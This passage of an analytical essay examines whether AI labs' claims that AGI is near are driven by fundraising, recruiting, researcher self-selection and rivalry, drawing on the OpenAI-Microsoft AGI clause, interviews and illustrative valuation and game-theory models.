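Investors must also find the date believable. In the example, an investor who thinks the company has less than a 2.8 percent chance of meeting its three-year date will value it below the ten-year figure. That threshold is low, so investors can think a near date is fairly unlikely and still pay more because of it.

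### What OpenAI told its investors

The formula shows that lab leaders have a motive, but not that they act on it. The best evidence that they do comes from OpenAI's early years. At a public event in the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman answered that he had no idea. He said the company had never had revenue and had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, but Altman said he really believed it.

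Merchant opens his AI Now Institute study of generative AI business models with this exchange. He argues that OpenAI offered investors AGI in place of a business plan. The company made AGI its official goal in its April 2018 charter, two months after it announced that Elon Musk, one of its main backers, was leaving. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019. That July, it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft under a headline about building "beneficial AGI".

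Merchant concludes that OpenAI has used the term "AGI" most often at crucial moments in its fundraising, or when it wanted to remind reporters of the stakes. He adds that using the term can draw attention away from scandals. In May 2024, after the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, the company announced a new safety council and said its next model would bring it further along its "path to AGI".

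The pattern is weaker than Merchant suggests. The largest deal in his timeline is Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023, and he notes that OpenAI's statement about it did not mention AGI. Microsoft's researchers did report "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, but not until two months after the companies announced the deal. OpenAI has also raised money so often that almost anything it publishes will come out close to a funding round. Merchant doesn't compare how often OpenAI mentioned AGI in fundraising months and in other months, which would be a fair test.

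His timeline also contains evidence that the goal came before the need for money. By Altman's account, OpenAI's leaders tried in early 2017 to work out a plausible path to AGI, estimated how much computing it would take, and realised that they would need billions of dollars a year, which was more than they thought a non-profit could raise. Altman has an interest in telling the story this way, but OpenAI already discussed human-level AI in its 2015 launch statement, when it said it had no need to make a financial return. Its founders therefore probably didn't invent the goal to attract investors, but found that a goal they already had attracted them.

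Merchant also points to interest rates. OpenAI grew during a decade when rates were very low and investors were happy to wait for companies such as Uber to make a profit. In the formula, r was low, so a distant payoff lost little of its value. The Federal Reserve raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and lab leaders began giving nearer dates for general AI in late 2024. The sequence fits the view that claims raise money, but AI models also improved a great deal over the same years, so we can't separate the two causes by timing alone.

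### From promise to requirement

By the formula, the vague and distant promises of deep hype are worth little today. A near date is worth more, but everyone can see if it is missed. Someone who only wanted to raise money would therefore want a date that sounded near without being a commitment. Amodei's habit of naming a near date and adding that it could take longer comes close to this. But an honest forecaster would use the same wording to express real uncertainty, so it is weak evidence about his motives.

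Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital is especially receptive to such promises. Venture investors put money into many young companies, expect most of them to fail, and rely on a few very large successes. A fund that backs ten companies equally and loses everything on nine needs the tenth to return ten times its stake to break even. Such an investor will prefer a small chance of a huge payoff to a good chance of a modest one. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that hype makes the opportunity seem about to disappear, so investors fear missing out and act before checking the claim.

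Sociologists of expectations study how shared forecasts affect what people build. One of them, Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar whose work Belsunces Gonçalves draws on, argued in the 1990s that promises about technology tend to turn into requirements once they attract funding. If funders accept engineers' promise that something will be possible, they write it into budgets and schedules, and the engineers then have to deliver it. Competitors adopt the same target to avoid falling behind. Moore's law is the usual example. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals and forecast that this would continue, and chipmakers later planned their factories around his forecast.

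Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments could also give its leaders a strong reason to keep sounding confident if they came to think that progress would be slower than they had hoped. They couldn't simply lower their forecast, because suppliers are building data centres for demand that the company told them to expect. A lab's public timeline might therefore respond slowly to bad news, even if its leaders were sincere when they first gave it.

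Funding can also help make a forecast come true. When investors provide money because they expect AGI soon, it pays for chips and researchers that speed up the work. So even if a forecast proves accurate, money may have played a part in it.

### The complaint in 2019

Critics were making the funding argument in 2019, well before the labs had a mass market. They objected to organisations that expected AGI within twenty years but kept many of their reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build it sooner. Outsiders could not disprove such a forecast. The critics thought money had gradually led the whole field to expect AGI sooner, because a project leader who asks for a large sum has to argue that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is close. They did not think most forecasters were consciously lying.

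One of their examples is the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union selected his Human Brain Project for a programme worth about a billion euros. Scientists had not simulated a human brain by 2019, but Markram had secured the funding six years before the deadline.

Their other main example was Japan's Fifth Generation project. The government began it in 1982 to build intelligent machines out of many processors that would reason logically in parallel. By 1992 the government had spent about $400 million, and the project was ending without having met many of its goals.

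The Japanese project had a large effect on funding in the United States. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department began a major programme on intelligent systems, including tanks, partly to compete with Japan. The *New York Times* reported in 1992 that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win more government support. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, complained that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the start. In this case, some of the people with a motive to exaggerate did not work on the project but wanted money for a rival one.

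The strongest reply to the critics from others in the field was that one could argue just as convincingly that researchers had reasons to exaggerate how far away AGI was. In 2019 a scientist who predicted AGI soon risked looking foolish, and many researchers feared losing their funding if inflated expectations collapsed. Yann LeCun said repeatedly that truly intelligent machines were very far off. VentureBeat reported in December 2018 that neither Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, nor Hassabis thought AGI was anywhere close.

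A related reply was that researchers could raise money without claiming that AGI was near. They could say that AGI was decades away but that narrower systems would soon transform medicine and industry. Funders would still see the field as important, and the researchers would avoid awkward questions about danger. This is a serious problem for the funding argument as it stood in 2019, but it is less serious now, because a useful narrow product can justify an ordinary investment much more easily than one of hundreds of billions of dollars.

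Others pointed out that many of the people with the shortest timelines worked for non-profits. The critics could answer that non-profits need donors, and that urgent warnings bring in donations.

Later events have also undercut the critics' belief that the technical case for AGI arriving soon was weak. Six years later, one participant in the debate admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects and said that its promoters had been right about the general direction. The promoters may still have had a financial motive, but that did not make them wrong.

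### How AGI became a contract term

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, included terms that depended on whether OpenAI achieved AGI. If it did, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The 2019 contract defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter did. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported this when the contract became an exhibit in Musk's court case against Altman. Willison traced the terms over time in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

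The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test, which The Information revealed in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Under the reported wording, OpenAI did not need to have earned those profits already.

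At the time of the report, OpenAI didn't expect to make its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. The test therefore protected Microsoft well, since it could not lose its rights until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

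The companies changed the process again in October 2025. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. The companies would still stop sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI.

Six months later they removed that consequence too. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and Directions on Microsoft take the phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone.

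| Agreement | How the companies would establish AGI | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Charter definition | Microsoft loses its commercial rights |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft loses its commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Revenue sharing and some exclusive rights end |
| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

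This history complicates the view that the claims raise money. Under the first agreement, Microsoft could lose the technology it was paying for once OpenAI reached AGI, which OpenAI said was near. Microsoft invested anyway, then negotiated until AGI no longer threatened its access to the technology. An investor can find the prospect of AGI attractive and still refuse to let the company that benefits from the claim decide when AGI has been achieved.

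The changes also reduced the consequences of saying that AGI had arrived, as Brockman did in September. Before April 2026, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have started a dispute or a review by experts.

### Reasons investors might not reward the claim

Investors should eventually stop listening to a company that keeps getting its forecasts wrong. In the illustrative example, an investor buys in when the company says AGI is three years away. If AGI is still three years away when that time has passed, the investment is worth no more than before, and the investor has missed the 73 percent gain that a 20 percent annual return would have brought. An executive who expects to raise money again therefore has a reason to avoid predicting dates that are likely to prove wrong.

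Investors already punish companies that miss revenue forecasts. In October 2026 OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Commentators took the gap as a sign that AI companies were weaker than their leaders claimed. But that shortfall came to light within a month, whereas a three-year forecast gives a company time to raise money several times before the date arrives, and early investors may have sold their shares by then.

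The credibility objection is still strong against the idea that lab leaders name dates they don't believe. It is weaker if they are sincere optimists, because they don't expect to be proved wrong. The labs also haven't had a clear public failure like the one that ended the Fifth Generation project. Recent progress has been close to what their leaders predicted, so investors have had little reason to stop listening.

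Lab leaders also talk about the dangers of AI, which seems unlikely to attract investors, because a technology that might kill people can lead to lawsuits, regulation and public anger. Merchant reports that Google held back a chatbot like ChatGPT partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. Amodei's call for the industry to slow its releases is even harder to explain as fundraising, since slower releases would delay investors' returns.

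Merchant answers that warnings make a product seem powerful. An executive who hears that a product might be dangerously capable may conclude that it can also replace a lot of expensive labour. In February 2019 OpenAI said that its text generator GPT-2 was too risky to release in full, which brought the company more attention than anything since its founding. It announced its for-profit arm the next month and Microsoft's investment in July. Anthropic presented itself as a company devoted to AI safety and began in 2021 with $124 million, a record at the time for a company trying to build general-purpose AI.

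These cases show that warnings don't necessarily scare investors away, but they don't show that the warnings attracted them. Anthropic's investors were also backing a team that had built some of the best language models in the world. Merchant's argument is hard to test because he counts both promises and warnings as marketing. If he would also have seen a lab leader's silence about danger as marketing, then talk of danger can't be evidence for his view.

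The most important objection to this view today is that the companies now have revenue. In 2019 Altman had nothing to offer investors except AGI, but investors can now value OpenAI or Anthropic like other fast-growing companies. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's recovery from slower growth to demand for its newer models and its products for businesses. OpenAI has also turned to advertising, which Altman once called a last resort. It said in August 2026 that this business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year.

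Revenue growth could justify a lot of spending without any claims about AGI. If Anthropic's revenue kept rising by 47 percent a quarter for another year, it would reach about $79 billion a quarter, or more than $300 billion a year. That would make $895 billion of commitments look manageable. But the growth rate has already fallen from 144 percent in the second quarter.

The formula shows why a lab with good products might still want to talk about AGI. Suppose its ordinary business has an even chance of being worth $1 trillion in three years. At a required return of 20 percent, that chance is worth about $0.29 trillion today, a little less than the illustrative company that is ten years from AGI. If that company were three years from AGI, it would be worth four times as much as the ordinary business. Investors who expect AGI soon therefore have a reason to pay much more for the lab's shares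 than its revenue alone would justify.

Competition strengthens that reason. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, and Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If several labs sell similar models, they may have to keep cutting prices until none of them earns much. An investor who believes that one lab will soon build AGI can hope that it will escape this competition, instead of having to assume that the price cuts will continue.

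## The view that the claims attract staff, and that believers join

A lab that has raised enough money still has to hire people who can build the models, and few people can. Leaders may say that AGI is near because saying so helps them recruit and keep staff. Alternatively, people who already believe it may be more likely to join and stay, which would leave opinion inside the labs far from opinion outside without anyone planning it. Of these two explanations, only the first gives leaders a reason to make the claim in public.

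### What a lab can offer besides salary

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the culture of San Francisco's AI industry, told Qureshi of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that companies were offering researchers $100 million packages because so few people had the necessary skills. She said the labs spent their first five years talking mainly to potential recruits and investors, which she called "marketing to the in-group". An executive with little interest in AI safety might still talk about it, she said, because the best researchers cared about it. Sun thinks this arguably describes much of what Altman has said about safety.

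She was talking about safety rather than dates, but a near date should appeal to the same people. A researcher who believes it would think that she can work on what may be the most important invention in history, and that she could miss it if she spends five more years at a university.

A company without an attractive mission has to offer more cash. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its rivals. TheZvi wrote in *AI #122* that nobody wanted to work for Meta or on its products, so its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had decided to pay whatever it took, including signing bonuses of $100 million. OpenAI's leaders told staff that they felt as if someone had "broken into our home" and that they were "recalibrating comp", according to the headline of a 2025 report by Schiffer in gwern.net's *‘AI economics’ directory*. OpenAI's mission helped it, but not enough for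 it to ignore what Meta was paying. The size of Meta's bonuses doesn't measure the value of a mission, since researchers may also have disliked Meta's products or managers.

Shares make the forecast part of the pay. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies offer a researcher the same salary. One adds $8 million in cash over four years. The other, an AGI lab, adds shares worth $2 million today. They will be worth $20 million if the lab builds AGI within the four years, and will otherwise stay at $2 million. If p is the researcher's own estimate of the chance that the lab succeeds, the average value of the shares to her, in millions of dollars, is:

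value of the shares = 2 + 18p

A researcher who puts the chance at 5 percent values the shares at $2.9 million and takes the cash, while one who puts it at 50 percent values them at $11 million and takes the shares. The two offers are worth the same to a researcher who puts the chance at one third. A lab that can persuade recruits that AGI is near can therefore pay them less cash, and the recruits who accept will mostly be those who believe it.

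The calculation leaves out risk, and many people would prefer a certain $8 million to a gamble that averages $11 million. Also, p is the chance that this particular lab succeeds, so someone who is sure that AGI is near but thinks a rival will build it should turn the shares down.

Fear of losing their income can make shares in an AI lab more attractive to staff than the average payoff suggests. If AI takes over most paid work, people who live on a salary will lose their income just as the owners of AI companies become very rich. People in Silicon Valley call those left behind the "permanent underclass", the subject of a *New York Times* essay by Sun that went viral, according to Truex's *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*. Shares in a lab would insure against this, because they would pay most if salaries disappeared.

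Sun told 80,000 Hours that the phrase is in many ways an "edgy joke" and that most people who use it don't take it literally. But she wrote about it because she had met many young workers who had looked for jobs at AI labs for this reason. A close friend, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to join labs, and had chosen dissertation topics that would suit the labs. This is one student's account of one cohort, and large salaries would attract students even if none of them feared an underclass. Sun accepts that ordinary interest in money is part of the reason, but thinks that so many people are moving to so few companies partly because the AI community keeps telling them they need a stake.

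The recruiting explanation is weaker than the fundraising one in one respect, because researchers are much better than most investors at judging whether AI is improving. They can test the public models, ask friends inside a lab about the next one, and see for themselves once they are hired. If a lab promised AGI in two years while its models had stopped improving, its staff would be the first to know, and its rivals would be glad to hire them. So a wish to recruit may explain why leaders stress their most exciting expectations, but it is a poor explanation for expectations unsupported by evidence.

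Leaders could also make the pitch to candidates privately. Public statements have the advantage of reaching students who haven't yet chosen a field and whom no recruiter would think to call.

### How opinion can shift without anyone changing their mind

A selection effect is a pattern of opinion in a group that comes from who joins and who leaves, rather than from what members learn there. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 qualified researchers, 200 expect AGI within five years and 800 do not. Thirty percent of the believers join AGI labs, but only 5 percent of the doubters do. Each year after that, 10 percent of the remaining believers and 30 percent of the remaining doubters leave the labs.

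| Illustrative group | Expect AGI soon | Doubt it | Share who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All qualified researchers | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Those who join labs | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Those still there after three years | 44 | 14 | 76% |

Nobody in the example learned anything or changed their mind, yet belief in near AGI is almost four times as common inside the labs as in the whole pool. The general rule is easiest to write with odds, meaning the number of believers for each doubter:

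odds inside = odds outside × (believers' joining rate ÷ doubters' joining rate) × (believers' staying rate ÷ doubters' staying rate)

The ratio here is 0.25 × 6 × 2.1, or about 3.2 believers for each doubter. Most of the shift comes from who joins, because believers would still have made up 60 percent of the staff if both groups had left at the same rate.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a case that resembles this sorting. In *What just happened?* (2026), he recalls a talk that Jan Leike gave to DeepMind's safety team in 2019. Leike argued that AGI might be about six years away, because existing methods would keep improving as researchers made the models larger. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at DeepMind was sympathetic apart from Legg. In 2021 Leike moved to OpenAI, where Amodei had already led the scaling up of GPT-3 based on similar ideas. Ngo doesn't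 give Leike's reasons for moving, so the case is only suggestive. It does show that a lab whose founders wanted AGI could be staffed largely by people who didn't expect it soon.

The example fits the best-known departures less well, because the people who left still expected AGI. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Sutskever left it to found another lab, Safe Superintelligence. Since both stayed in the industry, the example describes AGI labs as a group better than it describes any single company.

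Growth can also weaken the effect. If the labs in the example hired another 200 people, and 30 percent of them expected AGI soon, believers would fall from 76 percent of the staff to 40 percent. Labs with thousands of employees have to hire many people who simply want a good engineering job. Ngo thinks nearly all researchers who work on making models more capable, as opposed to safer, respond mainly to their immediate incentives. But the founders and early employees, who give the interviews, would still hold most senior posts.

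If the people who understood the evidence best in 2019 were also the most likely to expect AGI soon, then labs that attracted believers would also have attracted the best-informed researchers. The numbers in the table would be the same, but the gap between these researchers and everyone else would be a reason to trust the labs more.

### What lab researchers told Sun in private

Sun interviewed friends, acquaintances and strangers who work as researchers at the leading labs, always off the record. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. She told 80,000 Hours that almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. She also said it is not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everyone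 at something like 10 percent.

She then asked why they were building it. The most common answer was the hope that AI, if it went well, would cure all diseases and make goods so cheap that people could live comfortably on a universal basic income. Many also believed that somebody would build AGI whatever they did. A worried researcher at Anthropic might reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic stopped, so it was better to stay and make a safer product. Sun said such a person might also decide to "get my bag" and own part of the future.

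Each of these reasons is stronger if AGI is close. If it were forty years away, a researcher would have little need to hurry to buy a stake, and she couldn't argue that a rival would build it next year if her own lab stopped. A researcher who believes AGI is near therefore has a motive to keep believing it, because she would otherwise lose part of her justification for the job.

The interviews are useful because the researchers had no investors to impress, and remarks like "I have no idea what a teenager should do" would do little to attract recruits. But nobody can check off-the-record remarks, and people whom a journalist meets through friends and at parties are not a representative sample. Sun also asked mostly about AI's effects, so she learned more about why people work at labs than about when they expect AGI.

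A public appeal gives some evidence of what lab employees expect. About 1,300 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the newsletter of Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Someone who thought AI was decades away from doing AI research would have little reason to sign. However, signing took little effort, and employees with longer timelines had no comparable petition to sign.

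### Good intentions and motivated reasoning

A person can reason in a self-serving way without being greedy. Ngo's essay is about people who went to work on AI because they feared it. They did alignment research, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend, and planned to advance it faster than AI's abilities. Ngo argues that they mostly did the opposite, and helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic race toward AGI in the name of safety.

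He blames their reliance on arguments about each project's distant consequences. The future could go so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which her own project helps. He writes that inside the labs this led to "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without the project. People wanted to matter and were afraid of wasting their potential, and the projects that seemed to matter most also tended to bring money, prestige and closeness to power.

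One of his examples is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, a senior OpenAI researcher, presenting it as alignment work and arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. The argument persuaded several researchers who cared about safety to join. ChatGPT, OpenAI's most successful product, later inherited much of WebGPT's code, according to Ngo, and a researcher from the period described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

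Similar reasoning appears in *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, which Ngo quotes. Amodei, then at OpenAI, told Hao in 2019 that the lab wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". For anyone at OpenAI who accepted this, making the model more powerful was part of making it safe, so they didn't have to choose between the two.

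Ngo includes himself in the criticism. When he reread an old post that criticised the alignment community's silence about the labs, he found that he had downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. The AI Now Institute, whose politics are very different from his, also says that the people who warn most loudly about AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

Readers of an earlier essay in the series, also titled *What just happened?*, suggested explanations that don't require self-deception. One thought it was much easier to make AI more capable than to make it safe, so people who tried to do both would make more progress on capability. This reader added that anyone who draws attention to AGI will prompt some people to race toward it. The founders of AI companies, in this reader's view, come from the people who either doubt the danger or think winning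 the race will let them reduce it. Another reader agreed with Ngo that Altman and other leaders had benefited from the alignment community in recruiting and fundraising.

Ngo's argument is also more about whether it was right to build AGI than whether AGI was near. He thinks the people he criticises were largely correct about how near it was. He writes that AI has come much closer to AGI, and that researchers made this progress without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

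Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues more generally in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that an idea spreads easily if it relieves a tension between other things people believe. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to see themselves as good. Kulveit expects them to favour ideas that make them heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future. Popular examples are the ideas that it is better if "the good guys" build AGI, and that one has to be close to the work to make it safe.

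Kulveit writes about a different belief, that AI should succeed humanity, and deliberately sets aside whether the ideas he describes are true. Sun met some prominent people with similar views, including one who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AGI. She thinks few lab employees agree with them.

His mechanism only partly fits beliefs about timelines. Believing that AGI is near relieves some tension, because a person can tell herself that nobody could stop it now and that a careful builder is better than a careless one, but it also brings the danger closer. The most comfortable belief for someone in Kulveit's dilemma would be that AGI is fifty years away, since she could then enjoy the work while the risk fell on later generations. The researchers Sun met sounded frightened, which would be surprising if they had chosen their beliefs for comfort.

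### The older communities behind the goal

In a 2024 paper, two other critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, trace the labs' idea of AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL after the movements' initials. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the values behind the goal of building AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century.

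The first four movements are about transforming humanity. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond human biology, and extropians add a faith in free markets and limitless growth. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring about the singularity. Cosmists hope that our digital descendants will remake the universe. The other three are more about ethics and method. Rationalists train themselves to reason better, and many of them have concluded that AI matters more than anything else. Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good. Longtermists hold that the far future, which could contain vast numbers of people, should count for more than almost anything happening today.

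Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a detailed summary of the paper, describes how these movements supplied some of the labs' early money. The investor Peter Thiel backed Hassabis after a 2010 conference on the singularity. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, $500 million of it from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist.

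The movements also gave recruits two reasons to join. Some members expected AGI to abolish disease and poverty, while others feared that it would kill everyone unless the right people built it. Gebru and Torres argue that people use both beliefs to justify building it. This would explain how people with opposite expectations could join the same company.

The paper has drawn strong objections. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine associated with effective altruism, said that the paper treats very different philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Globaia itself notes that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies. The funding links are real, but they are better evidence of a social network than of a shared creed, and they don't show that today's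 labs inherited eugenicists' values.

Ngo, who comes from this community himself, makes a narrower complaint. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to him, quotes his view that rationalists treated informal arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were, partly because of their strong emotional wish to save the world. The rationalists then put a lot of effort into winning over sceptics, with effects he considers largely regrettable.

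Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, goes further and compares belief in AGI with belief in a conspiracy. He finds magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a longing for transcendence in both. The comparison fits people who stay certain that AGI is coming no matter how often the predicted date slips. It fits lab employees less well, because their employers do have unreleased models and some lab leaders now give dates.

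Even if one of these histories is entirely right, the forecast could still be correct, because people can pick up a true belief from an eccentric community. In 2019 Leike's colleagues could have dismissed his six-year timeline as the sort of thing that AI safety people say, but they would have learned less about the next six years than by examining his argument. Social pressure can also encourage doubt. Sun said that journalists lose status with their colleagues if they take extreme AI risk seriously, and that her editors almost always ask whether a claim about AI's abilities is "just marketing".

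These movements are also decades old, which makes them a poor explanation for a recent change. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil, one of their best-known figures, predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. The movements can help explain why the labs made AGI their goal and why certain people joined, but not why Hassabis shortened his own forecast so sharply during 2026. The tendency of believers to join can't explain that either, because he was at the same company throughout.

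### Whether researchers who change labs for money doubt the forecasts

In July 2025, while Meta was hiring from OpenAI, *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry* (Romero, 2025) argued that researchers who changed companies for higher pay expected AGI to take much longer than the few years they claimed. Romero reasoned that researchers who were already rich wouldn't leave a lab that was about to change the world. They would "jump ship" only if all the labs were going to reach AGI together, which he thought unlikely, or if none was going to reach it at all. He allowed that they might be "carelessly unintrospective" rather than dishonest, and he made an exception for Sutskever, who had refused to sell out even for $32 billion.

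The labs were closer together than Romero assumed. In the same month, xAI's Grok 4 came within one point of OpenAI's o3-pro on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. A researcher who thought that several labs would reach AGI at about the same time could move between them without giving up a place in history. She might also think, realistically, that her old lab would reach AGI just as soon without her.

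More importantly, a short timeline can be a reason to accept a large pay offer. A researcher who earns $1 million a year has $30 million of salary ahead of her if she expects to work for another thirty years, but only $3 million if she expects AI to replace her in three. An offer of $100 million is worth about three times her remaining salary in the first case and thirty-three times in the second. The people in Sun's interviews who wanted to secure their position before AGI arrived reasoned similarly.

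Romero's argument works better against researchers who expect abundance for everyone. If AGI will soon make houses and cars nearly free, a $100 million bonus buys little that they wouldn't get anyway, so they have less reason to give up work they consider historic. But few people are certain enough of that future to turn down that much money.

Whether staff who changed companies kept their old shares would be better evidence of what they believed than the move itself. Someone who expected OpenAI to build AGI within two years should have been very reluctant to sell its stock, even when leaving for a job at Meta.

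## The view that rivals and governments reward bold claims

According to this view, a lab that sounds cautious about how soon AGI will arrive while its competitors sound confident loses customers, staff and attention, so its leaders make bolder forecasts than they would without rivals. Governments may also reward bold forecasts, because officials who think AGI is near have a reason to offer labs land, electricity and lighter rules.

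### A game between two labs

A simple game shows how rivalry could push two labs into bold forecasts that neither wants to make. Suppose each lab must choose between a modest forecast and a bold one without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are points, and more points are better.

| Illustrative payoffs | Lab B is modest | Lab B is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is modest | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
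| Lab A is bold | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B is modest, lab A gets 4 points by being bold and 3 by being modest. If B is bold, A gets 2 by being bold and 1 by being modest. A therefore gets one more point by being bold whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both labs end up bold with 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both were modest.

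The points stand for what labs compete for, including customers, press coverage, researchers and investment. A bank choosing an AI supplier for the next five years may prefer the lab that expects to be furthest ahead. Journalists tend to put the boldest line in the headline, as Axios did with Brockman's. Researchers and investors can each choose only a few labs, so one lab's gain is partly another's loss.

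The numbers in the table would result if each bold forecast had two effects. It moves 1.5 points from the rival to the lab that makes it, and it takes half a point from each lab by making the public and regulators more suspicious of the industry. A lab that is bold alone gets 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4, and its modest rival gets 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If both are bold, the transfers cancel out and each lab gets 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The lab that makes a forecast gets all of the benefit but only half of the harm from the added suspicion.

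A penalty for wrong forecasts could discourage bold claims. Because boldness is worth one point, a lab would choose modesty if its expected penalty were more than one point. The penalty would have to be larger for labs that sincerely believe their optimistic forecasts. Just over 2 points would deter a lab that saw a 50 percent chance of missing its date, but it would take more than 10 to deter one that saw a 10 percent chance.

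Repetition could also break it, since labs make forecasts year after year. Suppose each lab stays modest until the other makes a bold forecast, and is then bold forever. Compared with staying modest, a lab that makes the first bold forecast gains one point in that round and loses one point in every later round. Staying modest is therefore a sound choice if there is always at least an even chance of another round. The big labs surely expect to compete again next year, so they could stay modest in this version of the game. In practice, such a truce would be hard to keep, because a lab can't easily tell whether a rival shortened its forecast to get attention or because an experiment went well. New labs also keep entering the field, and they wouldn't be part of the truce.

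The payoffs may be wrong in a more basic way. If bold forecasts bring new money into the whole industry, labs that make them help one another even while they compete. Two bold labs could then do better than two modest ones, and there would be no dilemma. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*. They think that when many companies repeat similar predictions, the industry appears to know where it is going. They add that talk of fierce competition helps companies make their staff work harder and raises the companies' market value.

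### When one lab's ambition changed another's

Letters later disclosed in court show that OpenAI's founders started it partly because they worried that Google would build AGI first. Seven years later, at the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's managers responded within weeks by declaring a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In April it combined Google Brain with DeepMind, putting most of its AI research under Hassabis, who had wanted to build AGI from the start.

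Rivalry clearly changed what Google did, but Google was responding to ChatGPT's popularity and would have had to do so even if Altman had never mentioned AGI.

Meta is a better example of one lab's stated ambition affecting another's. Its lab had been known for papers rather than forecasts, but in January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build general intelligence too. He told The Verge that it was important to announce the goal because many of the best researchers wanted to work on more ambitious problems. He also said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of general intelligence, which *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes as a sign of how vague the goal is.

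A year later, Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg renamed Meta's AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs and wrote that superintelligence was now in sight. Meta's latest models had disappointed many developers that spring, so its claims became bolder just after it had fallen behind. That is hard to explain if leaders only report what they see in their own labs, although Zuckerberg could also see what his rivals were releasing. Meta also had no more need for outside investors in 2025 than in 2013. The main changes were in its competitors and the price of researchers, so this episode supports the rivalry and recruiting views about equally.

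The change of word also fits a contest in which a company's forecasts only have to be bolder than its rivals'. Once several labs had said they were building AGI, a company could no longer stand out by saying so.

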